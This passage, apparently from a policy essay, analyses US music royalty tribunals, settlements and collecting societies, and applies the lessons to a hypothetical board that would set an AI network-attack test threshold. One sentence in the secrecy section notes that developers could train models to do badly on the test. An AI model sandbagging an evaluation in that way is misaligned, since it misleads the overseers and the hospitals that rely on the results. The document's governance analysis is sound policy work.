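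The services had evidence that the real market worked somewhat like this. Executives from all three majors testified that their companies had never cut a price to an on-demand service to win more plays. The most awkward documents for the record companies came from Universal's bid to buy its rival EMI. Universal's representatives had told the Federal Trade Commission that the merger could lower prices, because both catalogues were essential and a single owner would charge less for the pair. Michael Katz, an economist for the broadcasters, pointed out that sellers who would earn more by cutting their prices must be charging more than a monopolist. Rubinfeld, who had advised Universal and EMI on the merger, acknowledged in Web IV that he had assumed the on-demand market was competitive.

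SoundExchange answered that piracy and YouTube kept prices down. Its witness, Eric Talley, had a plausible theory but had not measured the effect. SoundExchange also pointed to hard bargaining between labels and services, but Rubinfeld conceded under questioning that monopolists bargain too.

The parties then disputed whether any of this mattered in law. SoundExchange noted that the relevant part of the Copyright Act does not contain the words "effective competition". It argued that Congress had asked for a market price and that the on-demand market qualified as a market. It added that even the services' economists could not say where effective competition began.

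The judges held that they had to set the rate of an effectively competitive market, one where sellers regularly compete for buyers even if competition is far from perfect. They relied on earlier decisions and on an instruction to use "competitive" information. They compared the problem with the compulsory purchase of land. When a government needs every plot along a route, the owner of the last plot could demand far more than the land is worth, and courts have to decide whether to award the extra sum. The judges decided that must-have labels should not receive a similar premium. They accepted that competition is a matter of degree, but thought they could judge it from the evidence in each case.

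### Steering, and the experiments that tested it

The best evidence of competition came from the radio-style services. Because their software picks the songs, they can play more of one label's recordings if that label charges less, which the parties called steering. In June 2014 Pandora had signed a licence on those terms with Merlin, an agency that negotiates for thousands of independent labels.

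The real figures are secret, so Strickler (2025) uses invented ones in *Identifying an “Effectively Competitive” Market*. He is the Board's economics judge and helped to write the decision, so his account is partly a defence of it. In his example, Merlin's labels normally earn $2.00 from 1,000 plays at 20 cents per hundred. Pandora promises 15 per cent more plays in return for a 10 per cent lower price, so the labels now earn $2.07 from 1,150 plays. Strickler counts Pandora's saving as three cents, on the 150 extra plays alone, but the discount covers all 1,150. Those plays would have cost $2.30 at the old price, so Pandora saves 23 cents. The other labels lose 150 plays and 30 cents.

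SoundExchange doubted that a service could play the major labels' recordings less often without driving listeners away. Shapiro had asked Pandora to test this. For thirteen weeks in the summer of 2014, Pandora's research staff assigned listeners at random to a control group or to one of twelve test groups. For each major label, one group heard 30 per cent fewer of its recordings than the software would normally have chosen, and three others heard 15 per cent fewer, 15 per cent more and 30 per cent more. Listeners did not know they were in an experiment. Pandora then compared the average hours each group listened.

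Raising or lowering a label's plays by 15 per cent did not change listening hours by a statistically significant amount for any of the labels. A 30 per cent change did for Universal and Sony. A 15 per cent boost to a label with a fifth of all plays changes roughly one song in thirty, so plausibly few people noticed.

The test could have missed a change too small to reach statistical significance, and thirteen weeks may be too short for annoyed listeners to drift away. Pandora also ran the test itself and stood to gain from the result. But the test had a control group, random assignment and a measure of what people did, which made it much better than the other side's experiment. In that experiment, a Sony executive created stations around popular artists to show how closely radio-style services resembled on-demand ones. On iHeart, Meghan Trainor's best-selling song came up first 92 per cent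 of the time. The services replied that he had admitted, under cross-examination, to using a new account with no listening history. He had also registered the account's owner as a 25-year-old woman, because such listeners typically want hits.

#### Could every label be steered towards?

SoundExchange also objected that steering cannot set a price for everyone, because only the first label to sign a deal can gain. Suppose four labels have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of plays, and a service promises each of them 50 per cent more plays. Their shares would then add up to 150 per cent, so the service could not keep all four promises.

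Shapiro replied that the threat of losing plays to other labels was enough to make each label lower its price, even though the shares might end up close to where they began. Most price competition works this way, since shops that match each other's discounts need not gain any customers. An executive at a Merlin label supported him, and described signing as partly defensive, in case Pandora made similar deals with others. The judges agreed with Shapiro.

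The judges were more doubtful about how far the threat of steering would lower a major label's price. The experiments had shown that Pandora could shift plays, but not what price Universal or Sony would accept. Pandora's own finance chief conceded that it would have to pay a major more than it paid Merlin. SoundExchange argued that a major would refuse to be steered. The label could withhold its whole catalogue or insist on a contract that forbade steering. It could also demand a single payment in advance, after which further plays of its recordings would cost the service nothing and the service would save no money by switching to a rival that offered a discount.

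The judges ruled out all three responses because each depended on the must-have power that they had already decided to exclude. But the majors commonly put clauses against steering into their on-demand contracts, so the judges were describing a market in which sellers could not do something that real sellers often do. I think that was defensible, since a buyer who pays under threat of closure is hardly a willing buyer, but it was a policy choice. It also complicates Victor's criticism, because a tribunal that copies the market can still lower a rate substantially if it finds too little competition in the deals on which the rate is based.

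### iHeart's five cents

iHeart had its own steering agreement, with Warner. For about as many plays as Warner would have received anyway, iHeart went on paying the existing rate. For any plays beyond that number, it paid much less.

iHeart's experts argued that only the extra plays revealed a free bargain. Government had already fixed the price of the others, so the price Warner accepted for them was just an echo of the statutory rate. The experts divided the additional revenue that iHeart expected to pay by the additional plays, and arrived at five cents per hundred.

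The worry behind this method was reasonable. Setting rates from private deals could be circular if those deals follow the rates that tribunals set. Talley had raised another version of the problem. Suppose the official rate is 10 cents, a label would accept 15 and a service would pay 20. Without the official rate they would agree on something between 15 and 20, but with it the service pays 10. As a result, the judges see only the private deals made at low prices.

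The judges thought Talley's point was logically correct but had no evidence of how many deals were missing. They relied on the Merlin and Warner licences because both set rates below the one that would otherwise have applied, so the labels had accepted less money per play in return for more plays. Some parties had signed licences knowing that the licences might be used as evidence. The judges did not reject a licence for that reason alone, and left it to the other side to expose any trick in its terms.

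The judges did reject iHeart's arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures, that iHeart pays Warner 20 cents per hundred for 1,000 plays and five cents per hundred for another 200. The total is $2.10 for 1,200 plays, an average of 17.5 cents per hundred. By counting only the extra plays, iHeart's experts in effect priced the first 1,000 at nothing, though Warner would never have sold the last 200 without the first 1,000. SoundExchange compared this to a shop that sells one ice cream for $1 and two for $1.06, where nobody can buy just one for six cents.

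The judges kept the Warner licence as evidence and used its average price. SoundExchange had accepted that this was the right way to use the licence if the judges relied on it at all.

### How the judges reached 17 and 22

For free services, the judges had two licences to work from, one between Pandora and independent labels and one between iHeart and a major label. Major labels accounted for 65 per cent of plays on radio-style services and independents for 35 per cent. The judges weighted the two prices in those proportions and got 17 cents per hundred plays.

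For subscription services, the judges started with SoundExchange's 25 cents and cut it by 12 per cent, which they estimated from the evidence was how much steering would lower the price. That left 22 cents. Pandora had reached nearly the same figure from its Merlin licence, and the judges saw the similarity as a reason to make no further adjustments.

The Copyright Royalty Board's judges wrote that they had at first found it hard to reject any of several persuasive analyses, and then realised that each "reflected only a portion of the marketplace". Rubinfeld's ratio fitted people who pay for music, Pandora's licence fitted independent labels on free services, and the Warner licence fitted the majors. The judges illustrated this with a fable in which a king sends three men into a dark cave. The men report a beast with a lion's head, an eagle's wings and a horse's legs, but the cave holds a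 lion, an eagle and a horse. Averaging the parties' proposals would have been quicker, but it would have rewarded whoever opened with the most extreme figure.

The fable makes the experts look slightly more successful than they were, since the judges also rejected iHeart's calculation and Johnson's rates altogether. They used a model only where they had evidence for its main assumption. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2018, but that court gives royalty judges unusually wide latitude on technical questions, so its approval shows that their reasoning was sound enough, not that 17 cents was correct.

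#### What the method cost

The hearing lasted from 27 April to 3 June 2015. The judges heard 47 witnesses, 16 of them experts, and admitted 660 exhibits totaling more than 12,000 pages. The next case, on rates from 2021, had fewer witnesses but more than 900,000 pages of exhibits, according to the D.C. Circuit. In that case, the judges set rates of 21 cents for free services and 26 cents for subscriptions.

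Outsiders cannot check the arithmetic in Web IV because the public version redacts the prices in both steering licences, the amount of steering that Pandora promised, and the names of some services that iHeart regarded as rivals. Readers can guess at the missing numbers. Pandora's published calculation gave about 12 cents for the Merlin licence at the lower of its two levels of steering. If the judges used that figure unchanged, the Warner licence must have averaged just under 20 cents, but the public text does not confirm this. In March 2025, more than four years after the rates expired, Pandora, SoundExchange and other parties were still filing papers with the Copyright Royalty Board for permission to use the unredacted decision.

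Companies would probably not have handed over their contracts without secrecy, and without the contracts the judges would have had only theories. But the secrecy also means that a small label outside Merlin cannot read the calculation its income depends on.

### Choosing the number for the network-attack test

The legislature that creates the network-attack board could give it either kind of instruction. Under the market version, it would tell the board to find the threshold that responsible developers already use. Suppose five developers have published limits. Two add safeguards after three successes in ten attempts, one after four, and two after five. The board would probably choose four. Developers would find it hard to call that limit unworkable, and the board would avoid much of the argument about how dangerous an attack might be.

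But the board would inherit any distortion in those limits. Must-have labels charge too much because they face too little competition, whereas here the distortion probably comes from competition itself. A developer that adds identity checks before its rivals loses customers to them, while hospitals bear much of the harm if it does not, so competition can push developers towards lax limits. Developers who expected the board to copy their limits would have a further reason to publish lenient ones, just as music companies signed licences with the next case in mind. I think a list of goals, like the one in section 801(b), suits this board better, because hospitals took no part in setting the practices it would otherwise copy. The legislature should rank the goals, though, which Congress never did for music.

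The board would then face rival models of risk. Suppose an AI model breaks into the mock network once in a hundred attempts. It has about a 90 per cent chance of failing all ten runs of the board's test, yet the criminal in the hospitals' account, with a thousand attempts, would almost certainly get in. The developers argue that defenders would notice the first few failures and shut that criminal out. Both calculations are right on their own assumptions, but they differ over whether failed attempts reduce the attacker's chances of getting in later.

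The board could test that directly. Its staff could run the same model 200 times, randomly assigning half the runs to a network with defenders on watch and half to one without. If the model succeeded 20 times against the unwatched network and twice against the watched one, the developers' argument would hold for watched networks. The board would still need to know how many hospitals have anyone watching, which it could learn from a survey. If some hospitals have round-the-clock security teams and others have none, an average would be as misleading as it was for McFadden's listeners. The board might set a separate threshold for each kind of network, and it could set the stricter one without deciding which side's experts were better.

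Someone other than the developer should run the experiment, or at least choose the conditions. Pandora's test persuaded the judges partly because it included changes large enough to fail. A developer that tested only against well-defended networks would not learn where its argument stops working.

iHeart's method has a counterpart too. A developer might argue that criminals can already use a rival's model that succeeds twice in ten attempts, so its own model, which succeeds three times, adds only one success and falls below the threshold. The next developer could say the same at four, and the one after that at five. Each release would look harmless beside the last, and no model would ever need safeguards. The board should measure what a model can do in total, even if it also wants to know how much is new.

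Secrecy would be harder to avoid than in music, because a full description of the mock network could help attackers, or help developers train their models to do badly on the test. The board could still publish the number of runs, the results for each kind of network and the calculation that links them to the threshold. A hospital could then see why the board chose two successes rather than four, even without knowing how the mock network was built.

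## Who captured the system, and what kept capture in check?

In Web IV, the record labels and the streaming services wanted opposite things, and both could afford good lawyers. Nearly every economist in the case worked for a party, but the judges heard about the flaws in each side's evidence from the other side. This check weakens when both sides of a bargain share an owner, or when the people who bear the cost cannot afford to take part.

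The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A favourable rule is worth a lot to each of the few firms in an industry but costs each of their many customers very little. The firms so have reason to pay for lawyers, research and lobbying, while most customers never hear about the rule. Stigler also noted that firms often want rules that keep new competitors out, so a strict rule can be a result of capture.

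His account fits music imperfectly, because the business is several industries with different interests. Large publishers and streaming services can usually defend their own interests. Songwriters and small publishers have relied on bigger companies and trade associations to bargain for them, and they make many of the complaints about capture. They object that the bigger companies settle cases on everyone's behalf, run the organisations that hold everyone's money, and keep the relevant facts to themselves.

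### The 9.1-cent settlement

In May 2021, in a case called Phonorecords IV, the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), the Nashville Songwriters Association International (NSAI) and the three major record labels asked the royalty judges to approve a deal. It would have kept the mechanical royalty on discs and downloads at 9.1 cents a song, where it had been since 2006, until the end of 2027. If approved, the deal would have bound every songwriter and record company in the country.

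The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2022) sets out the parties' practical reasons. The parties had spent tens of millions of dollars fighting over the rate between 2006 and 2008, and the judges had left it unchanged. By 2020 streaming brought in 83 per cent of recorded music revenue and discs and downloads only 15 per cent, so the publishers preferred to fight over streaming.

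Songwriters who still lived partly on record sales saw it differently. Monica Corton, an independent publisher, calculated what a songwriter earns from a ten-song vinyl album that sells for $25 to $50. She assumed that the record company gets half the retail price, or $12.50 to $25. At the official rate of 9.1 cents a song, the company owes 91 cents for all ten songs. But many recording contracts cut that rate by a quarter, which leaves 68 cents. The publisher usually splits that equally with the songwriter, who gets 34 cents for writing the whole album.

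#### Two arms of the same company

Universal, Sony and Warner each own a large music publisher as well as a record label. Their publishing arms are among the NMPA's biggest members, so the same three corporate groups had interests on both sides of the negotiation.

A group that owns both a label and a publisher has a reason to prefer a low rate, because the publisher splits its royalties with songwriters. If the rate falls by one cent, the label saves a cent on every song it sells. The publisher loses a cent on every song it owns, but about half of that cent would have gone to the songwriter. If the publisher owns as many of the songs sold as the label records, the group therefore gains about half a cent on each. On these figures, the group loses money only if its publisher owns more than twice as many.

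The NMPA and the labels replied that no publisher would accept a below-market rate, because its sister label's competitors would pay that rate too. The judges had accepted a similar argument in an earlier case. The argument shows that a low rate gives the majors no advantage over rival labels, but it does not answer the songwriters' point, because a company that owns both a publisher and a label can gain at songwriters' expense even if its rivals gain too.

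The judges did not make this calculation. They found no evidence of misconduct beyond the corporate structure, which in their words "raises a warning flag". They decided to look harder at the deal.

#### The side agreement

The labels and the NMPA had also signed a memorandum about licensing procedures and late fees. The request for approval mentioned it in one sentence, at the end of a section describing the parties. Under the official rules, a label that pays late owes up to 1.5 per cent a month. Publishers that joined the memorandum waived those fees, and it took effect only once the parties had asked the judges to approve the 9.1-cent rate.

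The NMPA and the labels called the memorandum routine and irrelevant, and said it was the fourth of its kind. They expected thousands of independent publishers to join. Songwriters had no part in the memorandum, although the waiver could reduce what they received. The judges also noticed a clause that let the NMPA seek a donation from publishers as they enrolled. The clause referred to an older agreement that nobody had put in the record.

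In March 2022 the judges refused to adopt the settlement. To keep up with inflation since 2006, the 9.1-cent rate would have had to rise to about 12 cents, and the judges saw no good reason to leave it unchanged for sixteen years. They also could not tell what the labels had given the publishers in return for that rate. They would not consider whether the NSAI spoke for songwriters, since owners can choose who represents them.

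Six weeks later the same parties filed a *Joint Motion to Adopt New Settlement of Statutory Royalty Rates and Terms* (2022), with a starting rate of 12 cents and yearly increases for inflation. The Copyright Royalty Board adopted it that December, and annual adjustments have brought the rate to 13.6 cents for 2027. The labels agreed to pay 32 per cent more without a trial, which suggests that the first deal was well below what they would accept, although by then they knew that the judges had mentioned 12 cents.

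The increase cost independent labels more than the majors, because each major could recover part of it through its own publisher, while a label with no publishing business paid it all. A2IM, a trade group of more than 600 independent labels, had not been a party to the deal and submitted *Comments of American Association of Independent Music on Proposed Rule* (2022).

### Who could afford to object

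Anyone bound by a proposed settlement can send comments. But under the Copyright Act, the judges may reject a deal as unreasonable only if a participant in the case objects. Otherwise they can refuse only terms that conflict with the law. The Songwriters Guild of America, which has about 4,500 members, sent long, hostile comments. It had not joined the case, so its comments could support a participant's objection but were not enough on their own for the judges to reject the deal as unreasonable.

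George Johnson, whose proposed rates the judges had rejected in Web IV, was the only participant who objected. He had no lawyer. One of his filings arrived four minutes after the deadline, and he accused the other parties of fraud but could not prove it. The judges accepted the late filing and found that his main complaints matched those of the people who had written in. If he had stayed out, the judges would have had no power to reject 9.1 cents as unreasonable.

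Most working songwriters could afford the $150 fee to join a case, but few could afford lawyers and economists. Johnson managed without either because a settlement is much easier to attack than a trial record. He only had to show that the deal was unreasonable, and he could do much of that with consumer price statistics.

#### The same formula for 2028

When the parties settled the rates for discs and downloads from 2028 to 2032, they had evidently learned from 2022. NMPA's *Motion to Adopt Settlement of Statutory Royalty Rates and Terms* (2026) keeps the inflation formula and declares that no other agreements are connected to the deal. The independent labels' association signed this time, as did the Music Artists Coalition, a non-profit group for music creators.

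The opponents had also learned, and the Songwriters Guild joined the case as a full participant, along with Word Collections, a company that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. Their objection therefore allows the judges to ask whether the deal is reasonable. The Songwriters Guild of America's *Objection to Proposed Subpart B Settlement* (2026) disputes the NMPA's statement that the two groups had "declined to join". The groups say they had asked in writing for detailed talks and did not see the terms until the others had filed them.

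They raise two objections to the rate itself. The first is that it would reset to 12 cents at the start of the new period. SCL, a society of composers and lyricists, shares this fear, but the motion gives it little support. The parties asked to keep the existing formula, which adjusts 12 cents for the change in consumer prices since late 2022. The rate could return to 12 cents only if prices fell back to their late-2022 level.

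Their other objection is better supported by the figures. The 12-cent starting rate made up for inflation only to the end of 2020. Prices then rose quickly, and by December 2022 a songwriter needed 13.6 cents to match what 9.1 cents had bought in 2006. If the formula had started at 13.6 cents, the 2027 rate would be about 15.4 cents. The parties settled in May 2022 without the full-year inflation figures, which are now available.

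The signatories have also promised not to present any evidence or argument against the deal, even on appeal, and not to demand documents from each other. If the judges adopt the terms for everyone, the record companies will leave the case within five business days of a request from the NMPA. Such promises are normal in private litigation, because parties are reluctant to settle with an opponent who can still contest the deal. But in a case that sets a public rate, they prevent the companies that have the sales figures from opposing the proposal, and the objectors do not have those figures. The judges can still order a party to file evidence.

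### Who runs the societies

Collecting societies and collectives handle money for people who mostly never attend a meeting. Four of them divide control in different ways.

| Body | Who chooses the directors | Who pays the running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Licensing Collective (US) | Publishers fill ten voting seats and songwriters four | Streaming and download services |
| ASCAP (US) | Members elect twelve writers and twelve publishers | Members, out of their royalties |
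| BMI (US) | Shareholders | Songwriters and publishers, out of their royalties |
| SGAE (Spain) | Members, with more votes for those who earn more | Members, out of their royalties |

#### The Mechanical Licensing Collective

In the Music Modernization Act, Congress gave publishers ten votes on the board of the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) and songwriters four. The publishers on the board must all have different owners, and the songwriters must control their own publishing rights. According to MusicRow's *The MLC Marks Growth at Annual Membership Meeting* (2025), each group of members chooses its own directors. The songwriters therefore do not owe their seats to the publishers, but the publishers can outvote them whenever the two groups disagree.

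They are most likely to disagree about royalties with no known owner. When a streaming service plays a recording, somebody has to work out which song it contains and who owns that song. In February 2021 the services handed the MLC about $424 million in royalties that they had failed to match in earlier years (Cantrell, 2021, *The MLC Receives $424 Million In Historical Unmatched Royalties From DSPs*). The sum is $397 million at the rates the Copyright Royalty Board later made final.

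The law lets the MLC eventually divide leftover money among the owners it has already identified, in proportion to their market share. Billboard reported the independents' complaint that this rewards the major publishers, which have the largest shares and the best systems for matching their own songs. If the majors earned 60 per cent of identified royalties but only 10 per cent of unidentified ones, they would still receive 60 cents of each leftover dollar. A publisher on the board would gain if the MLC stopped searching for owners early.

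The MLC has not rushed to distribute the money by market share. Its chief executive told Congress in 2023 that it had distributed none that way (Ahrend, *Questions for the Record*, 2023). By May 2026 it had found owners for and paid out nearly $236 million of the historical royalties, leaving about $160 million, according to The MLC's *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026). Part of the remainder belongs to songs that the MLC has identified but whose owners have not claimed their shares.

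Payments by market share will begin in early 2027 with royalties from the MLC's own first month, January 2021. The MLC points out in *Looking One Year Ahead* that by then it will have held the 2021 money for about six years, twice the legal minimum. Less than $7 million remains from that first month. Fewer than one in twenty of the recordings still unmatched have earned more than a dollar in total, so a longer search would often cost more than it found. This is a good argument for distributing the recent money this way, but a weaker one for the older pool, where about two-fifths of the total had still not reached an owner in May.

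Critics have also questioned what the MLC does with the money it holds. *2027 Mechanical Royalty Rate Rises to 13.6 Cents* (2026), from The Trichordist, a site that campaigns for songwriters, includes an earlier article about the MLC's tax return. The MLC's holdings of publicly traded securities rose from $805 million to $1.2 billion during 2023. The law requires the MLC to keep unmatched royalties in an account that earns interest for their owners, and the site asks who would bear a loss on investments. The MLC replied that the total includes operating funds and royalties awaiting distribution, and that the law requires it to earn interest. The size of the holdings does not show misuse, but the MLC's explanation does not settle who would bear a loss.

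#### SGAE and the wheel

The Spanish society SGAE, which represents authors and publishers, had a more damaging problem. In July 2011 police who suspected managers of diverting money to private companies raided its Madrid headquarters and arrested its president. He resigned, and a court acquitted him about ten years later.

In 2017 police investigated a different scheme, known as "the wheel". Investigators suspected some members of registering lightly altered versions of old tunes as new works. Television channels then played the music in the middle of the night, sometimes too quietly to hear, and the society paid royalties on it. Some channels owned publishing companies that shared in those royalties, so those channels could get back part of what they had paid the society.

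SGAE gave more votes to members who earned more. Members who collected large sums from night-time television therefore gained influence over the rules that divided the money, and had a reason to vote against changing them. Members whose songs people actually listened to lost both income and votes. In 2019 the Spanish culture ministry asked a court to let it take over SGAE's management temporarily, and the court refused. The same year CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, expelled SGAE for a year.

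#### BMI's sale

BMI changed its purpose without any scandal. For most of its history, its broadcaster owners ran it as a non-profit that paid out what it collected after costs. In 2022 it announced that it would seek a profit. In November 2023 its owners agreed to sell it to investors led by the private equity firm New Mountain Capital, and the sale closed in February 2024.

BMI's songwriters and publishers are its suppliers, not its members, so they had no vote on the sale. BMI set aside $100 million of the proceeds for them. It argued that outside capital would let it invest in technology and increase royalty payments, and said it would keep about 15 per cent of its revenue for costs and a modest profit. Songwriters may be better off if revenue grows enough. But each extra percentage point of revenue that BMI keeps now goes to investors, and an unhappy songwriter's main remedy is to move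 to another society.

### Keeping the facts

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described a quieter form of influence in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Companies can overwhelm a regulator with more technical material than it or the public can process, until only the companies can take part. The 900,000 pages of exhibits in the internet radio case after Web IV are a plausible example, though no court has accused anyone there of submitting so much for that purpose.

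Withholding facts has caused clearer trouble in music. In Phonorecords IV, the parties decided on the public's behalf that their side agreement was irrelevant, and the judges answered that relevance was for the judges to decide. Because opponents had no right to demand documents at that stage, the judges refused to dismiss Johnson's concerns for lack of proof. They added that if anyone had to prove the deal reasonable, its supporters had failed to do so. As a result, the parties could not gain from an agreement that nobody else could read.

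Expertise can concentrate in the same way. The MLC hired the Harry Fox Agency, which the NMPA had owned until 2015, to help with matching. The Trichordist's *Copyright Office Regulates @MLC_US* drew attention to a complaint by Music Reports, another licensing company, that the MLC favoured the agency. Music Reports had a commercial interest in saying so, and the choice may have been sensible, because few companies had ever matched songs at that scale. A regulator that wants experienced contractors will often find that the industry has trained them.

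### How well the checks worked

The oldest check is the pair of antitrust decrees on ASCAP and BMI. They protect users well because the societies can neither refuse a licence nor charge similar users different rates without good reason. A coalition of broadcasters, hotels, restaurants and streaming services urged the Justice Department to keep the decrees during a review that began in 2019. The department closed it in January 2021 without asking the court to change them.

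The decrees do less for songwriters. In 1950 the government had ASCAP's decree amended to require the society to divide its money mainly by how often each song is performed, as measured by objective surveys. This limits how far powerful members can write the rules in their own favor, and SGAE's members had no similar protection from the wheel. But the government wrote the decrees to stop price fixing, and they did not prevent BMI from becoming a for-profit company or being sold, although the new owners remain bound by BMI's decree.

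The European Union tried to regulate the inside of the societies directly. Under its 2014 directive on collective management, a society must:

- act in the best interests of the owners it represents
- let them leave on no more than six months' notice
- keep their money apart from its own
- normally pay them within nine months of the end of the financial year
- publish an audited report each year

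Managers must declare their conflicts of interest annually, and a general meeting of members must approve the rules for dividing royalties.

These rules are sensible, but they still let a society give more votes to members who have earned more, provided the restriction on voting is fair and proportionate. The directive therefore allows the arrangement that helped the wheel to operate. Spain also did not fully carry the directive into law until 2018, two years late, and CISAC expelled SGAE the following year. The right to leave mostly helps owners who have another society to join. A major publisher can move its online rights to a society in another country, but a songwriter who earns a few hundred euros a year from local bars probably cannot find another society that would collect that money.

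#### Renewing the MLC

Congress gave the Register of Copyrights the power to review the MLC every five years and replace it after a review. The first review ran from January 2024 to June 2026, nearly half of the five-year period it was meant to govern. More than sixty parties commented, and most strongly supported the MLC. The Trichordist reported a filing in which the Artist Rights Institute and the publisher Abby North warned against a perfunctory review and alleged serious deficiencies in the MLC's data.

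The Register renewed the MLC's mandate and called the new licensing system "a great success", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC’s designation*. She also recommended better database tools, fuller figures on how much in royalties the MLC matches, and more openness about its investments. The critics had therefore achieved something, but these are only recommendations.

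Two features make replacement unlikely. First, the Register can renew the MLC or choose another body, but she cannot alter its board, according to The MLC (2026). If she thought four songwriters out of fourteen directors was too few, her only remedy would be to dismiss an organisation that pays out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Second, any candidate must have the backing of copyright owners who together represent most of the market, so the largest publishers can deny a rival the support it needs. A collective that served those publishers at everyone else's expense would win that backing more easily than one that displeased them.

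The Register's ordinary power to make rules has worked better. American songwriters can cancel an old publishing contract after a set period, often 35 years, and recover their copyrights. The MLC adopted a policy that let the former publisher keep collecting streaming royalties after a cancellation. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Termination Rights, Royalty Distributions, Ownership Transfers, Disputes, and the Music Modernization Act* set out a final rule that rejected the MLC's reading of the law. The Office corrected this one decision without having to threaten the MLC's existence or prove that its directors had acted in bad faith.

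Copyright owners may audit the MLC, but they have been slow to start. The Trichordist reported what its writer believed was the first audit notice, from Bridgeport Music, covering 2021 to 2023. An audit can find money that went to the wrong person, but it cannot change a policy that favours large publishers if the MLC applied that policy correctly. Audits also cost money, so they are worthwhile only for owners whose catalogues are large enough for the errors found to justify the expense.

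#### The services' complaint

The streaming services see the balance of power the other way round. By June 2026 they had spent a quarter of a billion dollars on setting up and running the MLC, according to DIMA's *U.S. Copyright Office’s Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement from their trade association. Their representative has a seat on the MLC's board but no vote. The MLC sued Spotify in 2024 over how it classified its Premium subscriptions, and has also been in a dispute with Pandora. The running costs that services pay can include the cost of enforcing the licence, so Spotify helps to pay the MLC's lawyers.

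Publishers answer that services can already use any song without asking, a privilege few buyers have. Congress divided the roles because a collector whose debtors controlled its budget and votes would be unlikely to chase them for payment.

Both complaints can be right because they concern different decisions. In negotiations over recordings, a service faces three labels whose catalogues it cannot do without. When the MLC decides how to handle unclaimed royalties, songwriters face a board on which publishers have a large majority. A single judgment about whether the royalty system is captured, and by whom, would miss this difference.

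### Seats, money and private deals on the network-attack board

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, which is a reason to give them seats on the network-attack board. But if they held five of the nine seats, they could raise the threshold from two successes to four whenever they agreed among themselves, however strong the other members' evidence. Separate elections for hospitals and banks would not prevent this, just as they do not give songwriters a majority at the MLC.

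A better arrangement would let developers sit on the board and answer questions without voting, as the services do at the MLC. The board would still need members who understand cyber-attacks, many of whom will have worked for developers or hope to. Members should publish their financial interests every year, as managers of European societies must, and stand aside from decisions that affect a recent employer. No company should hold two seats through different subsidiaries. Otherwise, a group that both builds models and runs hospitals' computer systems could represent two sides at once, as Universal, Sony and Warner did.

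Reserving seats for hospitals also raises the question of who fills them. A national chain with its own security team may not worry about a threshold of four, because its defenders would probably notice an attack, but a rural clinic has no defenders. If the chains pick the representative, the clinic is in much the same position as a songwriter who disagrees with the NSAI.

#### Paying for an opponent

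Part of the levy on developers could pay for objections. California's utilities regulator makes companies cover the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. If the board gave the clinic $50,000 to hire a tester, the clinic could run the disputed test itself instead of writing a letter about its concerns. Some of the money would go to weak objections, but the board should not have to depend on people objecting without pay. In 2022 a single unpaid objector, George Johnson, made possible a correction that raised an industry-wide rate by 32 per cent.

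The same care should apply to independent verification organisations, if the board lets private bodies run its test. If a developer chooses and pays its own tester, the tester will want to keep its business. The board could instead assign testers at published fees. Any sale of a testing organisation should also require the board's approval, because a non-profit the board trusted in 2027 might belong to an investor in one of the developers by 2030.

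An organisation's renewal should not depend on endorsements from the companies it tests. The board also needs smaller sanctions than dismissal, such as the power to overturn one result or order a change in the organisation's governance, because a board that can only renew or replace an organisation will usually renew it.

#### When the large developers have already agreed

Suppose the three largest developers agree among themselves on a threshold of four successes in ten attempts and ask the board to adopt it. The request has some value because it shows what the companies think they can carry out, and because a rule they helped write may lead to fewer lawsuits.

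However, the deal would be weaker evidence that four is safe than an ordinary royalty settlement is that a rate is reasonable, because a royalty settlement is between a party that pays and a party that gets paid. Here all three signatories would bear the cost of stricter safeguards, and none would bear most of the harm from an attack. The deal would resemble the 9.1-cent settlement, except that the people in the songwriters' position would not even have a trade association at the negotiations.

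The board should therefore treat the agreement as a proposal and publish it. The developers should have to disclose every connected deal, such as a promise that one company will share its test network with the others if they support the higher figure. Any hospital or bank that the threshold affects should be able to demand a review, even if it had not joined the case. The signatories should not be able to agree to stay silent. If an engineer at one of them has results showing that models with three successes can get into a real hospital network, the board needs to hear about it.

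The developers should then have to show that a threshold of four is reasonable. The board's staff could test models that score three or four, which would escape safeguards under the proposal but not under the board's threshold of two. If a developer refuses to hand over its internal test results, the board should assume that the results would not have helped the developer's case. The royalty judges did something similar with the side agreement.

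A strict agreement needs the same scrutiny. The three companies might propose a threshold of zero, with an identity-checking system that costs $5 million a year. That is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but half the income of a start-up that earns $10 million. Hospitals might welcome the proposal, and the large developers would lose some competitors. The board would have to ask whether a cheaper safeguard gives the same protection, and it should put that question to the start-up, which was probably absent when the others agreed.

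## How did tribunals cope when the technology changed?

A royalty rule can fail even if nobody has captured the body that wrote it, because the music business may change while the rule stays in force. For most of the twentieth century, American lawmakers reacted to such changes late or left the old rule alone. Streaming rules now use formulas that adjust automatically, but in 2024 Spotify reduced what it owed under the formula by counting audiobooks as part of what its subscribers were buying.

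### The player piano

A player piano plays without a pianist, using air that passes through holes in a paper roll to make the keys strike the right notes. By 1902 Americans were using more than 70,000 of them, and factories made at least a million rolls that year, but composers generally earned nothing from the rolls.

The music publisher White-Smith sued the Apollo Company for selling piano rolls of two of its songs. Ruwe recounts that the Supreme Court ruled against the publisher in 1908 because a roll did not hold the music in a form that people could "see and read". Copyright gave owners control over copies, and the Court took a copy to mean something like sheet music. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted the result because of earlier decisions, but thought that anything that mechanically reproduces the sounds of a composition should in principle count as a copy.

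The Court's definition depended on how the medium worked. A roll played the same tune as the sheet music, but the composer was paid only for the sheet music. Congress overrode the ruling in 1909 and gave copyright owners a right over mechanical reproductions. It added the statutory licence partly because one manufacturer, the Aeolian Company, had signed exclusive contracts with many publishers and might otherwise have controlled the trade in rolls.

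When Congress rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976, it defined copies and records to include those made by any method "now known or later developed". That wording covered compact discs and computer files without an amendment.

### Two cents for 67 years

The 1909 Act had a different weakness because Congress had written the rate into the statute. The licence applied to piano rolls, then to shellac discs, long-playing records and tapes, but the rate stayed at two cents a song. Prices rose sixfold, so a songwriter in 1976 needed about 12 cents to buy what two cents had bought in 1909. The new rate of 2.75 cents was worth less than a quarter of the original.

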